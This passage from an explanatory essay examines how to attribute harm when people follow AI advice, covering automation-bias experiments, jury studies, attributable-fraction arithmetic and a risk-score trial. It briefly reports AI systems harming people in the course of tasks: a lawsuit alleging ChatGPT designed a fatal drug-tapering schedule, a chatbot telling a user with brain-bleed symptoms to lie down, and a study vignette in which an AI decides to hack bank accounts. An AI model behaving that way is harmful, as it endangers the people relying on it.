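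The third is closest to the examples used so far. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died have sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed the schedule believing it was safe, her decision was uninformed in the way that matters to Hart and Honoré.

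OpenAI may still have a good defence, but it would concern duty. Tone relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia described as safe. The court rejected their claims because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and the ideas in a book are not a product. It didn't need to find that the readers' decision to eat the mushrooms broke the causal chain. The parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, perhaps to avoid the comparison with a book, since doctors clearly owe duties to their patients.

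### How people assign causality

Juries decide many American cases, so it matters how ordinary people judge causation when a human and an AI both contribute to a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. Participants read about a theft from hundreds of bank accounts and rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

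About 160 people took part in each of the two experiments that bear most directly on advice. In one, the human gave the instruction and the AI hacked the bank. In the other, the AI gave the instruction and the human hacked the bank. Each participant read only one version.

| What happened | Human as cause | AI as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
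| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

Participants rated a human who ordered the hack at 82, but an AI that gave the same order at 56. When the instruction was vague, they gave the higher rating to whoever decided to hack, although they rated a human who did so at 93 and an AI at 80.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people also judged how likely the losses would have been without the AI and without the human. When the AI ordered the hack and the human carried it out, the two estimates did not differ significantly. People apparently thought the theft depended about equally on both, yet they rated the human 28 points higher as a cause. A jury could therefore accept an auditor's but-for finding and still treat the human as the real cause.

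These figures don't transfer directly to the hospital, because a clinician who trusts a label, unlike a bank robber, doesn't mean to do wrong. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in a mental health setting, where people judged humans and AI systems roughly alike.

People can also shift blame away from an AI once they learn that it can't be at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two of four scenarios each, such as a harmful weight-loss plan or a loss of data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault. In the first round, 36% of jurors assigned some fault to the AI. In the second, jurors moved some of that fault to the victim or the user in 27% to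 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated.

Even a small shift in fault can be expensive. In Nguyen and colleagues' example of a $100,000 loss, a victim who is 1% at fault recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's share, but nothing under strict contributory negligence. Under Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which they also describe, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to their relative fault. The available causal measures don't supply percentages of fault, so intuitions of this kind may well fill the gap.

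### The position of human reviewers

Companies often put a human reviewer between an AI system and the people it affects. A reviewer who catches errors reduces harm, but one who doesn't may mainly serve to attract blame, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The experiments suggest this is a risk, since people rate a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role, and they shift some of the fault they would assign to an AI onto its user. Reviewers who reject an AI's medical advice also risk looking less reasonable if the patient is then harmed.

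An auditor should therefore not treat a reviewer's signature as evidence that the AI's output had no effect. A signature shows that someone approved the decision, but not that they had the information, time and authority to make a different one. If most competent clinicians would have missed the error given the same file and the same few minutes, it is hard to call the reviewer's approval an informed choice to run the risk.

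## How often does wrong advice change what people decide?

If a clinician sends a patient home after reading a wrong label, it helps to know how many of her colleagues would have done the same with and without the label. In the fictitious hospital, clinicians send home 40% of patients after wrong advice, 20% with no tool and 10% after correct advice. The closest real figures come from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it does not flag, even when other information shows the advice is wrong.

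Participants in these experiments usually diagnose written cases or answer questions, so nobody is harmed. The results are evidence about how AI output affects decisions. Learning how such decisions affect patients requires other evidence, such as trials that track patient outcomes.

### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction or announcement, such as when a clinician sends a patient home because a tool wrongly rated them "low risk". An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't detect it, such as when a clinician overlooks a patient because the tool failed to raise an alert.

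*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes how a significant number of oncologists who sorted mammograms with a computer's help failed to act when the computer missed an irregularity. When images were ambiguous, some took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that they needn't call the woman back.

Errors of omission are harder to measure because there is no advice for anyone to agree with. An experimenter can detect them only by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't, or with people whose tool raised the alert. Most recent experiments with language models plant a wrong answer, so they test errors of commission.

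### How experimenters measure influence

One design randomly assigns people to receive wrong advice, correct advice or no advice. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond chance variation is due to the advice. The effect of wrong advice can be measured against either correct advice or no advice, but many experiments include only one of these comparison groups.

Another design records each person's judgement before and after they see the advice. This shows which decisions changed, whereas comparing groups shows only how many more people decided one way. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, and those who have already committed to an answer may resist the advice more than those who see it first. A hospital that displays the label as soon as the file opens could therefore see more influence than a before-and-after experiment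 predicts.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often people accept advice when their first judgement wasn't recorded, by comparing an advised group with a control group, case by case. Advice can only change the decisions of people who would otherwise have disagreed with it, so the method divides the shift in decisions by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. In the fictitious hospital, 80% of clinicians without the tool would keep the patient, and the wrong label changes the decisions of 20% of all clinicians, so the acceptance rate is 20/80, or 25%. When the advised group agrees with the AI less often than the control group does, the method records zero, which hides any cases where people reacted against the advice.

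### One hospital, five rates

Suppose each clinician in the hospital records a decision before seeing the label, and that these first decisions are the same as they would be with no tool. Of the 1,000 patients who will get a wrong label, clinicians first decide to send 200 home and keep 800. They then see "low risk" and send home 200 of the 800 as well. Assume that the label never makes anyone keep a patient she was going to send home. Researchers could describe this behaviour in several ways:

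| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Excess error over correct advice | 40% − 10% | 30 points |
| Excess error over no tool | 40% − 20% | 20 points |
| Switches from right to wrong, among people who were right | 200 of 800 | 25% |
| Switches from right to wrong, among all decisions made with the tool | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |

The agreement rate overstates the tool's influence because half of the 400 patients would have gone home without it. An auditor who counts every discharge that matched the label would attribute 400 decisions to the tool, but there were 200 more discharges than there would have been with no tool, and 300 more than with correct advice. The 2% is low because it includes the 9,000 patients whose labels were correct, so it depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on how people respond when it is.

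The excess is also a net figure. If the wrong label made some clinicians suspicious, so that they kept 50 patients they would otherwise have sent home, it must also have led clinicians to send home 250 patients they would otherwise have kept, for the excess to be 200. Comparing groups can't reveal these opposing effects, but recording each clinician's decision before and after they see the label can.

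Two other terms are common in this literature. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines relative self-reliance as the share of cases in which people keep their own correct answer when the AI gives a wrong one. In the hospital, it is 75%. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people who were wrong adopt the AI's correct answer.

When the judgement is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

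weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose a clinician first puts a patient's risk at 40%, an AI tool puts it at 10%, and she settles on 25%. She has moved halfway to the tool's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. If she keeps patients in hospital when their risk is above 20%, she still keeps this one, but if her threshold is 30%, the advice leads her to discharge a patient she would have kept. An auditor therefore can't convert an average weight into a number of changed decisions without knowing people's thresholds.

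### Physicians who receive wrong answers

The most direct recent evidence is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

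Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis physicians ranked first, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These differences probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Also, if the scores cover all six cases, half of the cases in the flawed set contained no error. The trial is good evidence that the errors mattered, but because it had no group without AI, it can't establish that physicians with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

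Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the before-and-after design. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, and could then revise their own. CORA produced its errors itself, so they were more realistic than errors planted by researchers. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

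In 48 cases, a physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%) and gave it up in the other 17. The confidence interval is wide, from 51.0% to 78.4%, because there were so few cases.

The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians answered 44 of those (48%) wrongly on their own, and 61 (66%) wrongly after seeing CORA's answer. Someone who saw only the final answers might blame CORA for all 61 errors, although physicians had already made 44 errors before seeing its answer.

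Physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, and in 17 of those cases CORA's answer was wrong. Even those 17 switches may not all be due to CORA, since Chanda and colleagues had no group that looked at the questions twice without it. The other 6 occurred when CORA's answer was right, so wrong advice can't explain them. They came from 473 decisions in which physician and CORA were both right at first, which suggests that aimless changes of mind were uncommon. However, people whose answer has just been confirmed have little reason to reconsider it, so such changes may be more common without that confirmation.

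In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.51, using a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1.

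Like the 2% in the hospital, the 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the chance that a wrong estimate misleads an expert. Such estimates are also hard to make consistently, and an expert who said 27% the first time might well say 24% two weeks later without any help. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many of the 38 reversals were of this kind.

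### Members of the public

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran one of the few experiments that compare correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. In their first study, 359 people attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, Shaw and Nave randomly chose whether the chatbot would give the correct answer or confidently present the tempting one.

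People working alone answered 45.8% of questions correctly. With the chatbot available, they answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The margins of error are about three points. Wrong answers from the chatbot raised the error rate by 14 points compared with no chatbot, and by nearly 40 points compared with correct answers.

The experiment also shows that people can follow wrong advice much more often than it changes their answers. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time, but they opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the entire 14.3-point rise in errors came from the puzzles where they did, and the error rate on those puzzles rose by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). That is far below 79.8%, mainly because many people would have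 chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway.

Those 27 points measure only correctness. Some people may have replaced their own wrong answer with the chatbot's wrong answer, in which case the chatbot influenced them without adding an error. That switch doesn't matter in a puzzle, but it matters with a drug if one wrong dose is useless and another is toxic.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested decisions closer to those that worry regulators. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a web search. The others had to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the experimenters planted no errors in the chatbots'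 advice.

People chose the right course of action in 43% of cases across all groups, give or take 2 points, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant medical condition compared with people who had a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

A wrong decision after a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, because most people in the control group also decided wrongly. But the chatbots may still have had an effect despite the equal averages, if they misled some people and helped as many others. In the transcripts, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

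The transcripts also show people not using good advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their errors are a poor guide to those made by current models. Incomplete descriptions of symptoms depend less on the model. Bean and colleagues found them in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations they examined closely.

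Wrong advice can also do harm that accuracy scores don't measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given wrong AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when they could earn money for accuracy. If an experimenter counts both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as not correct, the score doesn't change when people switch from the first to the second. But the switch can be harmful, because someone who realizes they don't know a safe dose can ask a pharmacist. The AI in this experiment was almost always wrong by design, so the results don't show how a usually reliable one would affect people.

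### What older research found

The best-known early summary is a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as finding that clinicians dropped a correct judgement for a computer's wrong one 6% to 11% of the time across medical fields. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that erroneous decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, 20 errors in a hundred would become about 25. In the fictitious hospital, the wrong label raises errors from 20 in a hundred to 40, so it is much more persuasive than the systems in those reviews.

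*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

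The figures compare inexperienced readers' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after correct ones. The correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the readers would have managed alone, so the figures don't show that wrong suggestions misled them 60% of the time. The table lists the error rates in the experiments that allow at least one comparison.

| Experiment | Correct advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
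|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious hospital | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 29% | 54% | 69% |
| Chanda and colleagues, questions that CORA got wrong | Not measured | 48% | 66% |
| Trial in Pakistan, first-ranked diagnosis | 10% | Not measured | 24% (errors in half of the cases) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 20% | Not measured | 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 18% | Not measured | 55% |

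In the two experiments that also measured people without advice, wrong advice raised the error rate by 14 to 19 points over the unaided rate. Compared with the rate under correct advice, the error rate under wrong advice was 40 points higher for the puzzles and 60 points higher for the inexperienced mammogram readers. These tasks and participants are too different for an average to mean much. But as the gaps between columns show, an auditor who uses a figure measured against correct advice will overstate how much worse people did than they would have done with no tool.

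### What raises or lowers the rate

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an auditor should look for experiments that resemble the case being audited.

**Expertise** usually makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. The pathology experiment grouped participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong outputs, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found that participants with more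 advanced training had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias. It had only 20 participants, all residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Results also depend on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine used online crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found weaker evidence of the bias or none. A rate measured on crowd workers is therefore a poor estimate for a hospital, although the mammography experiment and the trial in Pakistan show that doctors are clearly susceptible too.

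**Workload** has a less consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds for half of the images. Experts switched from right to wrong equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280. But with the limit, their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the wrong answers they accepted were further from the truth. In a second study by Shaw and Nave, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall, but those who opened the chat followed wrong answers about as often as people without a limit (72% against 75%). A rushed clinician may make more mistakes for reasons unrelated to the tool, so haste by itself is weak evidence that the tool influenced her.

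**Confident wording** may make automation bias more likely, since language models phrase wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no direct test. There is better evidence on signals of doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, planted errors in three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

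Explanations and citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept their correct answer in 8 of 23.

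The difference is large, but Chanda and colleagues warn that they didn't vary the citations experimentally. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. An auditor could reasonably treat a plausible citation as a sign that the output was influential, but shouldn't treat the 35% and 92% figures as effects of the citation.

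Changing how a tool's advice is displayed may alter how often people follow it without making them better at spotting its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation affected how often people followed the advice, but didn't detectably affect how well they told correct advice from wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), access to a second opinion generally made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but also more likely to reject correct advice. However, a second opinion that supposedly came from another AI and mostly agreed with the first didn't significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice.

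### When people discount the advice

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Part of the resistance applies to advice from any source. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards anyone's advice, so the pathologists, at 51%, deferred more than usual. Even so, they crossed the 25% threshold to side with the AI in only 67 of 560 judgements.

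How often people see advice may matter as much as its source. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) asked 1,096 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. When participants always saw the computer's prediction after making their own, they accepted it 31% of the time. When they saw it for only some defendants, chosen at random, they accepted it 68% of the time. If the same holds for clinicians, each message from a tool that rarely gives advice may influence them more than each message from a tool that gives advice on every patient.

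An auditor who uses correct advice as the baseline should account for discounting, because the clinician who followed a wrong label might not have followed a correct one. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%).

### What carries over to real cases

Planted errors are usually more frequent than real ones. The trial in Pakistan put errors in half of its flawed recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 30% of their later suggestions. By comparison, cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of a medical language model, reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses and usually caught them. It is hard to know which way this difference biases the experiments. People who see many errors may become suspicious, which would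 make each error less persuasive than in practice. But experimenters choose errors meant to deceive, while some real errors are easy to notice.

An AI tool's real errors also tend to fall on hard cases. In the dermatology experiment, unaided physicians were wrong in 48% of the cases that CORA got wrong, but in only 27% of those it got right. An auditor who compared the 66% error rate after wrong advice with the physicians' overall unaided rate of 29% would find an excess of 37 points, about twice the 18 or 19 points that the before-and-after comparison gives. Experiments that plant errors at random avoid this problem, but an auditor working from hospital records needs to know how often clinicians err without the tool on the kind of patient it gets wrong.

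Being watched might make participants more careful than on an ordinary night shift, while knowing that no patient will suffer might make them less careful. In a third study by Shaw and Nave, immediate feedback and payment for correct answers reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Evidence from practice is scarcer, but *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The one-quarter figure is again a rate of agreement, so it may include clinicians who would have misread the trace without the computer.

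An average effect doesn't show who was swayed, even if it transfers perfectly to other settings. In Shaw and Nave's second study, the 170 participants who opened the chat once or never were about equally accurate whether the chatbot would have been right or wrong. Frequent users with no time limit answered 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

The hospital's clinicians could be divided in the same way. Perhaps a quarter of them send home everyone labelled "low risk", while the others ignore the tool and send home 20% as before. Together they would send home 40% of the patients with wrong labels, the same share as if every clinician were moderately influenced. But the label would have changed the decision for four in five of the patients whom the followers sent home, and for none of the others' patients. Across all 400 discharges the figure would be one in two, which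 wouldn't be right for any individual clinician.

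## How many harms in a group can be put down to the advice?

Clinicians in the fictitious hospital discharge 300 more patients in every 1,000 when the label is wrong than when it is correct. Half of the patients who go home come to harm, so 150 of those 300 do. If all 300 had stayed in hospital, 10% of them, or 30, would have come to harm. The wrong labels therefore add 120 harms per 1,000 patients.

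An auditor who knows nothing about the discharges can reach the same figure by counting harmed patients. These are the numbers per 1,000:

| Advice | Harmed at home | Harmed in hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| No tool | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Wrong advice | 200 | 60 | 260 |

The difference between wrong and correct advice is again 120. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, use the same arithmetic to estimate how many cancers are due to smoking.

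### The attributable fraction

The relative risk (RR) is the risk of harm with the wrong advice divided by the risk under the baseline. With correct advice as the baseline, it is 26% divided by 14%, or 1.86.

The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of harms, among people who received the wrong advice, that exceeds what the baseline would have produced. If R₁ is the risk with wrong advice and R₀ the risk under the baseline, then:

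attributable fraction among the exposed = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

Dividing the top and bottom of the first expression by R₀ gives the second. In the hospital, the result is 0.86/1.86, or 46%, which is 120 of the 260 harms. An auditor who has a relative risk from a study and a local count of harms can use the second expression to calculate the fraction, then multiply it by the count to get a number of cases. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* (Webster, 2022) describes this multiplication for hospital admissions.

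To find the share of all the hospital's harms, we also need p, the proportion of patients who received wrong advice. The overall risk is R₀ plus p(R₁ − R₀), and p(R₁ − R₀) is the excess. Dividing the excess by the overall risk, and then both by R₀, gives a formula named after Levin, whose 1953 work on cancer Faustini and Davoli (2020), in *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, credit with the idea of attributable risk:

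attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With p = 0.1, this is 0.0857/1.0857, or 7.9%. That is 120 of the 1,520 harms among all 10,000 patients.

An auditor who doesn't know how often the tool is wrong can get the same answer from the files of harmed patients. Of those 1,520 patients, 260 (17%) had a wrong label, and 46% of 17% is 7.9%. The auditor still needs a relative risk from another source, and it has to reflect causation. As Faustini and Davoli stress, the calculation assumes that every other cause of harm affects the two groups equally.

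### What the tool adds and what it prevents

Of the 1,000 patients with wrong labels, 260 come to harm, compared with 180 if no tool were used, so the wrong labels add 80 harms. Of the other 9,000 patients, whose labels are correct, 1,260 come to harm instead of 1,620, so the correct labels prevent 360. Overall, the tool prevents 280 harms.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 120 of 260 (46%) | How many harms after wrong labels would correct labels have prevented? |
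| 120 of 1,520 (7.9%) | How much would the hospital's total fall if the tool made no errors? |
| 80 of 260 (31%) | How many harms after wrong labels would not have happened without the tool? |
| 280 averted | Are patients safer overall because the hospital has the tool? |

The 280 averted harms do not make up for the harm a patient suffered after a wrong label, because the tool mostly protected other people.

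When the tool has a net benefit, the usual formula gives a negative fraction, here (1,520 − 1,800)/1,520, or −18%. Webster suggests reading a small negative fraction as cases prevented, but warns that large ones are meaningless because negative fractions have no lower limit. Dividing instead by the 1,800 harms that would have happened without the tool is clearer, and shows that the tool prevents about 16% of them.

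### Harms that would have happened later

The 120 extra harms would not have happened during the period studied. In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that an exposure can also help to cause harms that would have happened anyway. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains their distinction between excess and etiologic cases. Without the exposure, an excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study, and an etiologic case would not have occurred when it did. All excess cases are etiologic, but a harm that the exposure only brought forward within the study period is etiologic without being an excess case.

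Suppose a patient dies at home on Tuesday but would have died in hospital on Friday with the other label. If the hospital counts deaths within 30 days, he counts as one death with either label, so he adds nothing to the difference between the groups. If the hospital followed everyone until they died, the risk of death would be 100% in both groups and the attributable fraction would be zero, even if the wrong labels had shortened lives by many years.

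*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004) gives an example with two exposed people, each of whom has an identical unexposed twin. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later in the study. The other exposed person and their twin both survive it. The exposure hastened the only death among the exposed, so it helped cause 100% of the deaths in that group. But one in two people died in each group, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is 0%. Methods that account for timing do better but don't solve the problem. For example, a Cox model, the standard way to compare death rates over time, gives 29%.

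We can work out how large the gap could be in the hospital if we assume that a wrong label never makes a clinician keep a patient she would otherwise have discharged, and that going home never protects anyone. The label can then matter only to the 300 patients it sent home. Of these, 150 came to harm, including 30 who would also have come to harm in hospital. If going home brought the harm forward for all 30, the label played a causal part in 150 of the 260 harms (58%). If it did so for none, the figure stays at 120. The other 110 harmed patients would have been in the same place with a correct label.

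The data on decisions make this range narrow. With only the relative risk, an auditor couldn't rule out that the wrong labels had hastened all 260 harms. Vineis and Kriebel (2006) write in *Causal models in epidemiology* that the standard methods generally understate the etiologic share by an unknown amount. The formula also misses harms if wrong advice protects some people, as in the second account of Ann's medicine.

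Whether this matters depends on what the number is for. A hospital that wants to know how many harms better labels would prevent this year needs the number of excess cases. But Höfler reports that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later, so an accurate count of excess cases can still be too low for a lawsuit.

Researchers can also count the time lost. Morfeld shows that they can estimate the total years of life lost without knowing whose death the exposure hastened, provided that the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the exposure never protects anyone. This works for deaths from all causes, added up over the whole group, but estimating the years lost to one cause requires assumptions that nobody can test. In one of his realistic examples, the usual method overstated the years lost to lung cancer by more than 70%.

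### Why the fractions can add up to more than 100%

If the hospital had kept all 1,000 wrongly labelled patients in, 100 of them would have come to harm instead of 260, so 62% of the harms are attributable to the discharges. The wrong labels add 46%, which brings the total to 108%. The disease adds another 100%, because without it none of these patients would have come to harm.

The arithmetic is correct. The 120 excess harms required both a wrong label and a discharge, so preventing either would have prevented them, and they appear in both fractions. Vineis and Kriebel explain this with the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's "pies". Each pie is a sufficient set of conditions, as in the NESS test, and each slice is one of those conditions. Removing any slice prevents the disease in that case, unless another pie is complete, so one case can count fully towards every slice.

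Subtracting an attributable fraction from 100% doesn't give the share due to other causes, though people often read these fractions as parts of a single whole. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives an example from breast cancer, where the main known risk factors had an attributable fraction of about 25% and some researchers wrongly inferred that the remaining 75% was unexplained. Similarly, the 7.9% for wrong labels doesn't mean that clinicians or the disease caused the other 92.1%, so a supplier can't use it to calculate anyone else's share.

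The pies also show why the fraction can differ between hospitals that use the same tool. Vineis and Kriebel point out that a factor looks stronger where the other slices of its pie are common. If another hospital requires a second doctor to examine each patient before discharge, the same wrong labels will lead to fewer discharges and add fewer harms, so a relative risk from one hospital may be wrong for the other.

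### People in trouble ask for advice

Comparing people who received advice with people who didn't can give a badly misleading relative risk, because the two groups may already differ in their risk of harm. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's health. Among people with severe symptoms, 20% come to harm, and among those with mild symptoms, 2% do, whether or not they consult it. Half of its users have severe symptoms, compared with a tenth of non-users. Then 11% of users and 3.8% of non-users come to harm. The relative risk is 2.9, and by the formula, 65% of the harms among users are attributable to the chatbot.

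Severe symptoms make people more likely both to ask for advice and to come to harm, which epidemiologists call confounding. The usual remedy is to compare users and non-users with equally severe symptoms, then average the results over the whole population. In the example, this correctly reduces the attributable fraction to zero. But it works only if somebody recorded how severe people's symptoms were. A chat log contains only what the user typed about their symptoms, and people who never asked have no log.

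An auditor can avoid some of the problem by comparing users who asked nearly the same question and got different answers, like the two people who described a bleed around the brain in similar words. If the answers differ mostly by chance, the users who got the wrong answer should be much like those who got the right one.

The worry with the triage tool is that it errs on unusual patients. If the 1,000 mislabelled patients were sicker than the rest, so that 200 of them would have come to harm even with correct labels, the wrong labels would add only 60 harms. Comparing these patients with the other 9,000 would still give an estimate of 120.

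Court data can mislead in a similar way. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four Utah counties, where judges decide whether to release people after an arrest or require cash bail, money that a person must deposit to be released. In cases where a risk score recommended release but the judge didn't see the score, 14.0% of the people given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those the judge released. Bail may not have caused the difference, because judges tend to require it from people they think likely to reoffend. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't establish whether the score improved the judges' decisions.

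### A randomised trial of risk scores for judges

A randomised trial removes confounding because chance decides who receives the advice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first real-world trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", meaning release on a signed promise to return to court.

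Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the case numbers, because only the clerk who assigned them knew which came next. The first analysis used interim data from a longer trial and covered 1,891 people, with 12 months of follow-up. It included only each person's first arrest in the study.

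| | Judge didn't see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
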